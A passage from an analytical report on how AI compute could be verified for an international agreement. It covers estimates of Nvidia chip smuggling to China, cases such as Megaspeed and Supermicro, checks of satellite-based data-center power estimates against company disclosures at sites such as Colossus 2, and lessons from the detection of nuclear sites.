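The Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) summarizes a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity during routine monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US agents inspected a site alongside Singaporean police and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

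On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need licenses to ship US-controlled goods to these companies, and will probably be denied. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. One of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

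C4ADS used corporate records to trace Megaspeed's owners and found a network of people who "may have ties" to China. These ties are a reason to investigate further, but the records don't show where any missing chips are.

At least 22 months passed between the start of the inquiry and the listing. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that a Republican senator asked why it had taken so long, and that Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia had influenced the inquiry. Builders can put up a very large data center in that time. Under an agreement that counted chips, a state following the same procedure might still be investigating a missing shipment when the cluster containing those chips started running.

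### How many chips smugglers have moved

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of restricted chips, or perhaps a few thousand, into China in 2023. Its 2025 study estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in during 2024, with a 90% interval from roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

The basic calculation is simple:

chips smuggled in a year = number of sellers × chips per seller

Epoch's version, which follows CNAS closely, uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which multiply to about 117,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips per seller, because a reporter can count online shops but has little way to check how much each one sells.

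In the table, Epoch has converted the CNAS estimate to H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | — | — |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS chip count | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

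Epoch's total for both years is higher than ChinaTalk's because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more chips (466,000, compared with 378,000) and that more of them were newer models. The similarity of the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and CNAS's method inspired much of Epoch's model of sellers.

Epoch also made a second estimate from reported cases of diversion:

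smuggled total = reported chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch discounts them because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then assumes that investigators and reporters have detected about a quarter of all diversion, and gets a median of 530,000 H100e. Working backward, the discounts must cut the 282,000 to somewhere near 130,000. The detection rate matters enormously:

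| Share detected | Total implied by 130,000 detected H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 50% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Epoch based the 25% figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those are reasonable analogies, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. The estimate from sellers is higher, at 700,000 H100e. Epoch's final figure of about 660,000 combines the two estimates.

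The documented cases are about 43% of Epoch's final estimate before any discount, and perhaps 20% after it. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the documented total. If Megaspeed had an innocent explanation for its missing chips, the total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e.

Some of the smuggling figures may count the same chips, so analysts shouldn't add them together. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese dealers had sold over $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months, and repeatedly named Supermicro as a maker of the servers on offer. Prosecutors date the $510 million of diverted Supermicro servers to the first weeks of that period. Part of the gap in the Malaysian trade data could also come from the same shipments.

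Public records alone would have given a tiny fraction of these totals. At $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments that C4ADS found would contain about 450 chips. Adding the 56 chips in procurement records brings the total to about 0.1% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch's estimate. C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an underestimate.

### From missing chips to buildings

Bloomberg came closest to connecting restricted chips with particular sites on a large scale. In July 2025 it reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts, mostly in Xinjiang. Its reporters examined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. These were good evidence that the companies wanted the chips, but not of whether they had obtained them or how they would. If the companies had obtained them all,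 the sites would have held nearly as many chips as CNAS estimated smugglers moved in 2024.

In the other cases, investigators could show that chips had left the legal supply chain, or were missing from it, but did not publicly identify a Chinese data center where a large batch ended up. Procurement records name universities that bought a few chips, and reporters have seen photographs of smuggled chips in China, but neither kind of evidence leads to a large cluster.

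If Epoch's estimate of 660,000 H100e is right, the chips would need about 560 MW of IT power at Colossus 2's power use per H100e. That is over two and a half times the IT power of VNET's four running buildings in Ulanqab. The chips would probably need even more, because many are older and less efficient. They could be spread over dozens of ordinary data centers, or some could be in large buildings that analysts already know about and assume are full of Huawei chips.

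The first known clue came from a different place in each case:

| Case | First known clue | What outsiders added |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | US investigators; their original lead isn't public | The buyer's apparent parent company |
| Supermicro | Unclear; Commerce held shipments before charges became public | Reports of Supermicro servers on sale in China |
| Megaspeed | Commerce's monitoring in 2024 | Import totals and ownership |
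| Western China | Bloomberg's reading of Chinese documents | The whole case so far |

The sellers don't appear to have been the first to detect a problem in any of these cases. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after investigators asked for its records, and Supermicro's own check allegedly failed. But the comparison that revealed Megaspeed's missing chips used Nvidia's catalog of servers as one of its two sources, so sellers' records can still be valuable once someone has a reason to ask for them.

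### Responses from Nvidia and governments

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. The guilty pleas have made that claim untenable. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* quotes a Nvidia spokesman making a narrower argument. He said that data centers are so complex that building one from smuggled parts is very difficult, and that Nvidia won't repair restricted products. The lack of support is a disadvantage for buyers, but the alleged Supermicro shipments were complete servers, which are much easier to install than loose chips. Nvidia has since set up a board committee on export controls and announced a new compliance officer.

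Governments along the routes have tightened their checks. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, according to Fortune (2025). After the Megaspeed listing, Singapore's prime minister said that investigations were continuing and that he did not want companies using Singapore to get around US controls.

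American campaigners also want chips to report roughly where they are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund backs the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported accelerators. One way to do this is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away:

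maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

That would rule out mainland China and Hong Kong, unless someone had copied the chip's secret key and used it to answer in the chip's place. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion can delay a message from a nearby chip.

Dummy servers without working chips couldn't have responded. A real chip also can't respond if it is in storage, broken or offline, so an inspector would still have to check in person any chip that didn't respond.

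## Checking estimates against later disclosures

Companies sometimes publish figures that show how accurate an outside estimate was. Analysts can use these disclosures to check four claims: that an AI data center exists at a given place, how much power it has, which chips it holds and how many, and when it starts running. An analyst can be right about some of these and wrong about others at the same site.

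For example, Epoch AI named Microsoft's data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, on 4 November 2025, about a week before The Wall Street Journal (2025) covered its opening. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reported that the site had begun operating in October. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the first two buildings to 14 October, although Epoch may have chosen that date after Microsoft's announcement. Outsiders can't check Epoch's estimate of the site's size because Microsoft declined to tell the *Journal* how much electricity it would use. The site also missed Epoch's forecast that it would reach roughly a gigawatt in March 2026.

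### Error rates for power

Epoch AI has checked its cooling model against a site's true cooling capacity in two cases, and it describes the model's estimates there as "near-perfect". In other cases it compared the model with a second estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the second estimate.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted it to fit the same reference data, which reduced the largest error. A fair test would use sites that Epoch left out of the adjustment, or estimates published before the company disclosed anything. The reference values can also be wrong, since those calculated from chips depend on Epoch's assumptions about how much power the servers and network need.

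Epoch's estimates of IT power should generally be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. For an estimate of 500 MW, that range is about 357 to 700 MW. At that rate, roughly 20 of its 99 sites would have larger errors. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of the estimates would be within a factor of about 1.7.

The largest error in the comparison with reference values was a factor of 1.3 (100 ÷ 77). Epoch evidently expects larger errors at new sites than at those it used for tuning, which is sensible. A misidentified cooling system can cause a much larger error, as it did at Microsoft's Wisconsin site.

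### The first cluster at Colossus 2

Colossus 2 in Memphis is the best public test of estimates of both power and chips, because analysts published numbers for its first cluster long before the company did. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025. In September, they inferred from that count that the site had about 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators.

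SpaceX acquired xAI, the site's owner, in February 2026. SpaceX first publicly filed to sell shares on 20 May (Fortune, 2026). Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, lists "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" and approximately 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster. The filing is better evidence than a post by Elon Musk because a company can face legal penalties for false statements in it.

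The chip counts are the same, and 200 MW is within 5% of 210 MW. But the two power figures measure different things. The 200 MW is the heat that the chillers can remove, while the 210 MW appears to be the power of the servers alone. To convert the company's figure to IT power, Epoch AI adds its usual 14% for networking and other computing equipment:

210 MW × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW

At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would be about 335 MW of facility power.

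Epoch has to interpret "compute power" to do this, because the passage doesn't define it. The company's figures work out to about 1,909 watts per chip. Epoch's factors give about 1,836 watts for a GB200's share of a server and 2,093 watts with the network included. The company's figure is 4% above the first and 9% below the second, so "compute power" more likely means server power. If the company had already included the network, the IT power would be 210 MW rather than 239 MW.

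As an estimate of IT power, 200 MW was probably about 16% too low, which is within Epoch's usual error. Crews may have added chillers between the September images and the cluster's opening in October. If they didn't, each of the 121 chillers Epoch counted would have had to remove at least 1.98 MW of heat for the servers to run at full power, compared with the 1.65 MW implied by Epoch's estimate.

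The chip count is odd for the same reason. With Epoch's overheads, 200 MW of IT power would support only about 95,600 GB200s:

200,000,000 W ÷ 2,093 W ≈ 95,600

Ontiveros and colleagues' numbers work out to about 1,818 watts per chip, which leaves little or no power for the network. That omission may have offset a low estimate of the cooling by chance. Or they may have already known the planned number of chips and checked that the chillers were roughly consistent with it.

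Ontiveros and colleagues mention a post by Musk showing that some racks were in place at the site by July, and Epoch cites one that it describes as the final GPU count. It is unclear whether Musk had published the figure of 110,000 before the August image. Until that is known, the match is better evidence that analysts can estimate a cluster's power than that they can count its chips.

The type of chip, at least, must have come from another source. SpaceX gives 100,000 H100s and 130 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 1, or 1,300 watts per chip. At that rate, an analyst who assumed H100s at Colossus 2 would have estimated about 154,000 chips, or 154,000 H100e of computing capacity. That is a little over half of the 278,000 H100e that Epoch now gives for the first cluster there.

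### Later estimates that depend on the filing

Epoch's figures for the later stages of Colossus 2 can't serve as further tests, because they come from the same filing. Adding up its numbers and multiplying by 1.14 gives each of them:

| Stage | Chips added | Total compute power in the filing | Epoch's IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 430 MW | 490 MW |
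| Next phase | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 830 MW | 946 MW |

Epoch's estimate of 1,112,000 H100e for all three stages uses the same chip counts. Its entry for October 2025 now cites a filing that SpaceX published in May 2026, so a reader can't see what Epoch estimated at the time. Anyone who wants to check old estimates has to look for them in press reports and saved copies.

In the filing, the company still expected to bring the third stage online. Twelve days after the June amendment, Epoch counted the stage as running because the cooling and turbines looked sufficient. Cleanview had counted about 1.3 GW of temporary turbines for the site in mid-May. Epoch's estimate of the generation implies roughly 1,260 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, so the two trackers broadly agree about the power supply, but turbines don't show that all 220,000 chips were working.

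Another figure in SpaceX's filing suggests that many of the third-stage chips had at least arrived. The filing gives a combined 1.0 GW for the two Colossus sites on 31 March 2026, counting the power that installed chips can draw and excluding cooling. The first two clusters at Colossus 2 account for 430 MW. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW of IT power, or about 298 MW without network equipment. That leaves about 270 MW unaccounted for. SpaceX had most likely installed part of the third stage but not finished bringing it online. An agreement that limited installed chips would have applied to these chips in March, while one that limited running chips might not have applied until June.

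Even the company's construction time is hard to compare with images. According to the filing, the first cluster took 91 days, but Epoch's dates give 233 days from the first land clearing to operation. Counting back 91 days from Epoch's October date for the start of operation gives 20 July, so SpaceX may have started its count when the first racks went in.

### Musk's gigawatt claim

Analysts contradicted the company's claims about Colossus 2 in January 2026, and the filing later supported the analysts. Musk had announced that the site was the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Epoch replied on 19 January that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. 3DTested (2026) reported that the estimated cooling capacity was 350 MW and that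 Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May.

At the filing's rate of 2,000 watts per GB300, the servers for 550,000 chips would need about 1,100 MW. In June, SpaceX listed only 220,000 chips as online at Colossus 2, with 430 MW of compute power. Even if both clusters were already running in January, the whole facility would have needed less than 700 MW.

This test is more useful than the September match because the analysts showed that the owner's number was too high instead of repeating it. A state would need to do this if another state declared more equipment than it had. Detecting an understatement would require the same method, but the owner would then have a reason to hide the chillers.

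### Five forecasts for a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would likely pass one gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Its later records mostly give IT power, which can be converted to facility power by multiplying by peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), taken as 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for Colossus 2. Abilene's facility power is known to be 147 MW per building.

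The right factor is less clear for Meta and Microsoft, so the table gives a range for those two companies. Epoch's default for large cloud companies is 1.2, but DC Radar's *Every data center we're tracking* implies about 1.44 for Meta's Prometheus and 1.5 for Microsoft's Wisconsin site. DC Radar's is a third-party list that seems to copy Epoch's facility figures.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power in that month | When the records pass 1 GW |
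|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 751 MW | 23 March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 335 MW | 15 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 ("borderline") | 385–482 MW | Never, on current plans |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 442–531 MW | January to July 2027 (projected) |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 588 MW | About 1 November 2026 |

None of the five sites passed a gigawatt on time. New Carlisle was about two months late, Abilene three to four, and Colossus 2 about four. All four known Microsoft buildings at Fayetteville are running, but they need only 763 to 954 MW. Epoch AI has seen two more buildings under construction on the campus but doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

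All five forecasts were too early, so Epoch AI was probably too optimistic in general. If each forecast had been equally likely to be early or late, the chance of all five being too early would have been about 3%. However, the errors aren't fully independent, because the sites compete for the same equipment and workers. About half the US capacity that SynMax examined for the same period also opened late. Epoch AI describes its milestones as the earliest points at which it expects sites to reach a threshold, so some delay was more likely than an early finish.

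The estimates were closer on total capacity than on individual dates. They implied that the five sites, at a gigawatt or more each, would have at least 5 GW by the end of July. According to Epoch's later records, the sites had 4.2 to 4.5 GW. The total was this close partly because Colossus 2 had well over a gigawatt by then.

Epoch AI did better with two other predictions. It expected the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site to start in March 2026, and Microsoft gave the date as 16 April. It forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its figure for the end of November was 1,475,000. The Wisconsin date is the stronger result because Microsoft supplied the outcome, whereas the Colossus 2 outcome came from Epoch AI itself.

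### Outcomes that are also estimates

The same problem affects most of the table. Epoch AI estimated the crossing dates for New Carlisle and Abilene from how long earlier buildings took to open. Company statements support a few of the dates more directly. According to Epoch, an Oracle executive said on 10 September that six of Abilene's eight buildings had been delivered. At 147 MW each, six buildings would need 882 MW, so Abilene had almost certainly missed its July date.

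A projection can also become a "current" figure when its date arrives. On 2 October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put the site's IT power at 471 MW and projected 676 MW for 30 November. The database's end-of-November edition lists 676 MW as current. Epoch may have confirmed the increase, but an outsider can't tell from the matching numbers whether it did.

Some of the apparent delay at Prometheus may reflect a correction to Epoch's estimate rather than slow construction. A news report reposted on Elektrine gave Epoch's earlier estimate as 691 MW. Epoch now records 368 MW of IT power there from January to August 2026, or at most about 531 MW for the whole facility. Epoch therefore seems to have overestimated the capacity already at the site.

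The best evidence for dating operations at Prometheus is an infrared drone video taken on 31 August. It showed bright roof vents on four of six tents, and Epoch AI concluded that those four were running. Turbines with a capacity of 138.8 MW were operating at the adjacent power plant, about 69% of the plant's total, which fits well with four of six tents running. Epoch estimates that the four tents have 103 MW of IT power. The operating turbines could supply 1.35 times that, a plausible allowance for cooling and losses, so the video also modestly supports the size estimate.

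### Disagreements between trackers

Trackers often seem to disagree more than they do. At the start of 2026, Epoch listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis also ranks groups of campuses that can train a model together, and that SemiAnalysis's top two entries were Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio. Epoch usually treats distant campuses as separate data centers.

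The ranking also depends on whether it counts all computing or only AI. SemiAnalysis put Google's Columbus sites above a gigawatt in total, with about 500 MW for AI. Epoch estimated New Carlisle's IT power at 626 MW at the time, so New Carlisle would have ranked above Columbus on a list that counted only AI. A treaty would need to settle both definitions before two states could compare their estimates.

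Unlabeled power figures cause similar confusion. Ontiveros and colleagues give Colossus 1 about 300 MW, while Epoch gives it 340 MW of IT power. Without the 14% that Epoch adds for the network, its figure is 298 MW. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (2026) reported more than 500 MW installed at Prometheus in May, when Epoch listed 368 MW. The newsletter labels its figure AI compute, but the figure would fit Epoch's estimate if it were facility power instead.

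A disagreement about xAI and Anthropic is harder to explain. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues expected xAI to surpass Anthropic in data center capacity for a single training cluster by the end of that month. Epoch AI now estimates that New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, had 398 MW of IT power at that time. xAI's Colossus 2 had only about 200 MW of cooling in September, and its first cluster had not started. The prediction would fit Epoch's records if Ontiveros and colleagues counted both Colossus sites as one cluster. If they meant Colossus 2 alone, at least one of the two trackers was far off.

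Stargate's New Mexico site will provide a cleaner comparison, because the dates predicted by Oracle, Epoch and SemiAnalysis are already public and range from 2027 to 2029.

### How few estimates anyone has checked

Epoch's database covers 99 sites, but Epoch mentions only two true values for cooling capacity. Two good results are weak evidence about the error rate. If one estimate in five were off by more than a factor of 1.4, two randomly chosen estimates would still both be within that factor 64% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that at least 80% of estimates are within that factor, Epoch would need 14 successful checks in a row, all on sites it hadn't used to tune its method.

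Company statements add a few partial checks. SpaceX's filing covers the first cluster at Colossus 2. Oracle's power figure for Abilene matches a figure from the developer, which Epoch was already using, so Oracle's disclosure is a better check on the opening date than on Epoch's ability to estimate power. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch considers this consistent with the seven buildings it counted as operational at New Carlisle, but its estimate of Amazon's total stock of Trainium2 chips turned out to be far too high.

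Companies also choose what to disclose. SpaceX had a reason to publish its chip count when it was selling shares, while Microsoft did not disclose the power of its Georgia site. Sites with public figures tend to be large and well documented, which makes them easier to estimate. The error rate is probably higher at sites with no permits or company statements.

All of these company disclosures are about American sites, as are most of the 99 entries in Epoch AI's database, including 37 in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa. In China, Envision's planning form fits Epoch's estimate for the first phase of the Galaxy Campus, but the form was public before the site opened, so Epoch could have used it to make the estimate. Nobody has published a comparable check for Huawei's Horinger campus. The American comparisons wouldn't reveal any errors in how Epoch models Chinese-made chillers and cooling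 towers.

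## What states can see that public analysts cannot, and the reverse

Public analysts' results could understate what a government would detect, because governments have spies, intercepted communications, better satellites and the legal power to demand records. But the results could also overstate it, because the analysts have mostly practiced on sites that the owners advertise to investors. Outsiders can't compare the two effects directly, since intelligence agencies don't publish what they know about AI data centers. Nuclear weapons programs allow an indirect comparison, because governments and outsiders have looked for the same hidden facilities, and the rough dates when each found some of them are now public.

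### Satellite images and radar

In August 2019, President Trump tweeted a classified satellite photograph of a failed Iranian missile launch. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) explains how open-source analysts used the photograph's angle and shadows to identify its probable source as USA 224, an American spy satellite. They also worked out that its resolution was 10 centimeters or better, about three times as sharp as most of the best commercial images. A one-meter chiller fan covers about 9 pixels at 30 centimeters and almost 80 at 10 centimeters. The extra detail should make it easier to tell an air-cooled condenser from an evaporative tower, though this is an inference. Confusing the two led to Epoch's mistaken 1.5 GW estimate for Microsoft's Wisconsin site.

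The gap is also closing. Morić and Korda note that Maxar and Airbus sell software-enhanced images that they claim are equivalent to 15 centimeters, and that in 2021 a company called Albedo got a US license to sell images at around 10. (Software can sharpen an image but can't reliably restore what the camera missed.)

Radar works at night and through most cloud, so it could fill the gaps that weather leaves in ordinary satellite images. Commercial satellites carry it too, with resolutions down to 25 centimeters, according to *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021). There is no public information on how much better military radar is or whether it reveals anything useful about a data center.

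Governments with their own satellites can probably photograph a site more often than Epoch, whose sharp images of Colossus 2 and Horinger have gaps of three to five months. But Glaser and Niemeyer caution that very few countries can redirect a satellite at short notice, and that watching one site almost continuously may be impractical even with a large fleet.

Reviewing satellite images also takes many analysts. According to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), commercial satellites take sharp images of millions of square kilometers a day, while one analyst can review about 100 square kilometers a day. At that rate, reviewing China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would take 96,000 working days, or about 380 analysts for a year. A large intelligence agency might manage that, but it would do much better with a tip about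 where to look.

Governments may also have been ahead in thermal imaging. No company had a high-resolution thermal satellite until SatVu launched its first in the summer of 2023. Military satellites may have had this ability long before, but no public evidence shows how good they are at it. The Stanford team used the commercial images to confirm that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. Analysts similarly ask whether a newly finished data center is running.

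### Intercepts, informants and records

Glaser and Niemeyer write that governments can use intercepted communications and human sources to identify suspicious places, which satellites can then watch more closely. A *New York Times* article gave Epoch a similar lead in Mississippi, but an agency's tip might come from someone who wasn't supposed to disclose it.

A large AI project involves many people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state could limit a secret project to a small group of vetted staff, and that automation could shrink the group further. No intelligence agency is publicly known to have found an AI cluster through an informant or an intercept, so the value of these sources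 for AI is inferred from other fields.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain another country's grid data by espionage and look for unexplained consumption. They cite the precedent of economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. That method worked for a whole economy, but Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse data to reveal only large violations.

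Governments' power to demand records is much better established. Under the Blue Lantern program, the US State Department checks defense exports before it grants a license and again after shipment. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and Wasil and colleagues describe how one such report led investigators to a bribery scheme and over $100 million in criminal proceeds. In the clearest example for AI chips, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a request that a public analyst could not have forced Nvidia to answer.

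A state can compel disclosure only within its jurisdiction. The United States can compel Nvidia to hand over its customer list, but it can't compel Huawei or a utility in Inner Mongolia. To learn about a cluster built from Chinese chips, American officials would need spies or estimates much like those public analysts make.

Official estimates aren't always better than those of public analysts. For example, the Commerce Department's public figure for Huawei's 2025 chip output was a quarter of SemiAnalysis's estimate, the one Epoch trusts most. Intelligence agencies may have believed a different figure, and the department had a reason to prefer a low one, which would suggest that its export controls were working. But another state couldn't see the agencies' secret estimate, so it could judge only the public one.

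### American and Chinese sites

Most of the evidence that outsiders can measure AI data centers comes from the United States, where owners and regulators publish a great deal. In China, Epoch had to guess VNET's tenant and infer Horinger's chips from Huawei's sales.

Epoch's coverage also appears to be lower in China than the 46% it has worldwide. Its estimates for Horinger and VNET's campus add up to about 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's H20 chips at Zhangbei would add about 32,000, and the first phase of Envision's Galaxy Campus about 56,000 if it has as many H100e per megawatt as Horinger, for a total of roughly 290,000. Epoch attributed 1.12 million H100e to China at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or those that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the four campuses hold at most about 26% of China's own capacity. The true share is probably lower, because China has bought more chips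 since then.

This comparison only weakly supports the view that public results overstate detection, because the Chinese sites weren't hidden either. Huawei held a ceremony at Horinger, and Envision's subsidiary filed a form with exact coordinates. Epoch started with American sites, so the gap may reflect where it looked first and how well it can search Chinese documents. A government with many Chinese speakers might close much of the gap without secret sources.

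The form from Datong, whose public version left the coordinates blank, better indicates what could go wrong. Officials can withhold a location far more easily than a builder can hide a building. A government that decided to break an agreement would presumably stop publishing such forms for the site and tell the builder not to hold a ceremony.

Chinese analysts can read the same American permits and company filings as Epoch, so Epoch's results for the United States are a fair guide to the least that China could find there today. They are a worse guide to what the United States could find in China, or to what either country could find if the other began keeping its data centers secret.

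### Who found the nuclear sites first

| Site | Government knowledge | First public identification | What outsiders lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo fields at Yumen and Hami, China | US probably knew earlier; date not public | 30 June and 26 July 2021 | Whether the silos held working missiles |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | US suspicions from about late 2001 | Location on 14 August 2002, purpose in December | Iran's purchasing records |
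| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Before Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007 | After the bombing | Photographs from inside |

#### China's missile silos

Outsiders came closest to matching governments in the summer of 2021. Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California identified about 119 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. Twenty-six days after that finding became public, the Federation of American Scientists reported about 110 more near Hami, in Xinjiang, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. A third field, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, became public on 12 August. A US Air Force research institute found it, so it isn't clear that this discovery was independent of the government.

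Public analysts detected the missile silo field at Hami soon after construction began. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* dates the first construction to the start of March 2021, less than five months before the announcement. By the announcement, crews had put up dome-shaped shelters over at least 14 silos and cleared soil for 19 more.

Silos are unusually easy for analysts to find. Morić and Korda explain that states build them far from cities, to designs that have changed little in 70 years, and that digging one American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic meters of earth. Analysts also knew what to look for because they had already seen new Chinese silos at a training area in Inner Mongolia. Epoch similarly recognized Amazon's buildings in Mississippi because it had seen those in Indiana.

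The US government said it wasn't surprised. Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, tweeted that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). The tweet could mean that it knew about these particular fields or only that it had warned of a Chinese buildup. Morić and Korda think the government likely knew about many of the silos already. Outsiders therefore located the silos too, but probably not before the government did.

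Public analysts did less well at learning what was inside the silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States* later argued that there was considerable uncertainty about whether the silos were operational, because the supporting facilities were still under construction. According to the Federation's *What Did the DOD Know About Chinese Missiles in the Latest PRC*, *Bloomberg* reported in January 2024 on US intelligence that corruption had damaged China's missile program and that some silo lids might not work properly. A satellite image can show that a silo has a lid or that a data center has chillers, but it takes another source to learn whether the lid works or whether the racks are empty.

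#### Natanz

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, gets much of the credit for exposing Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz. It named the site at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. But the US government had reportedly briefed the IAEA nearly three months earlier, according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012).

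*NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post by researcher Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk, uses press reports to reconstruct what was known about Natanz before December 2002. For about a year before then, American analysts had been growing more confident that Iran was building an enrichment plant there, based on reconnaissance images of two enormous holes in the ground and information about Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates, and a few people in Vienna checked them against commercial satellite photographs.

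The opposition group correctly located the site but misidentified it as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, was the first to publicly identify it as a centrifuge plant, in December 2002 (Lewis 2007, *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*). Outsiders took about four months to work out the site's purpose after learning its location, even though it was front-page news around the world.

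Lewis thinks the purchasing information came partly from Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network that supplied Iran. US intelligence had reportedly recruited him. A government tracing AI chips might similarly learn more from one broker than from satellite images.

#### The Syrian reactor

Public analysts did worst in Syria. Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert, on 6 September 2007, and analysts found the site in commercial images only afterwards. In April 2008 the US government released photographs taken inside the building and said it was a reactor for making plutonium. Officials told reporters that they had noticed the building earlier but hadn't been confident of its purpose until they received photographs in the spring of 2007, so overhead images weren't enough for the United States either.

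Syria had hidden the reactor's shape behind outer walls and a false roof, and it planned to cool the reactor with water from the Euphrates, so it needed no cooling tower. Glaser and Niemeyer reproduce a Google Earth satellite image from August 2007 that shows the site shortly before the attack. Evidently, images of a secret facility can be publicly available without anyone in the public recognizing it.

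The IAEA had also missed the Syrian reactor. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the IAEA's older inspection agreements, which concentrated on sites that states had declared. The agency concluded that the Syrian building was "very likely" a reactor several years after it was bombed.

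#### What the cases have in common

Outsiders eventually located the construction in all three cases, though only after other people had drawn attention to Natanz and Al Kibar. Governments were better at learning what a building was for and what was happening inside it. For AI data centers, that advantage would matter most in identifying the chips and their users, where public estimates are weakest.

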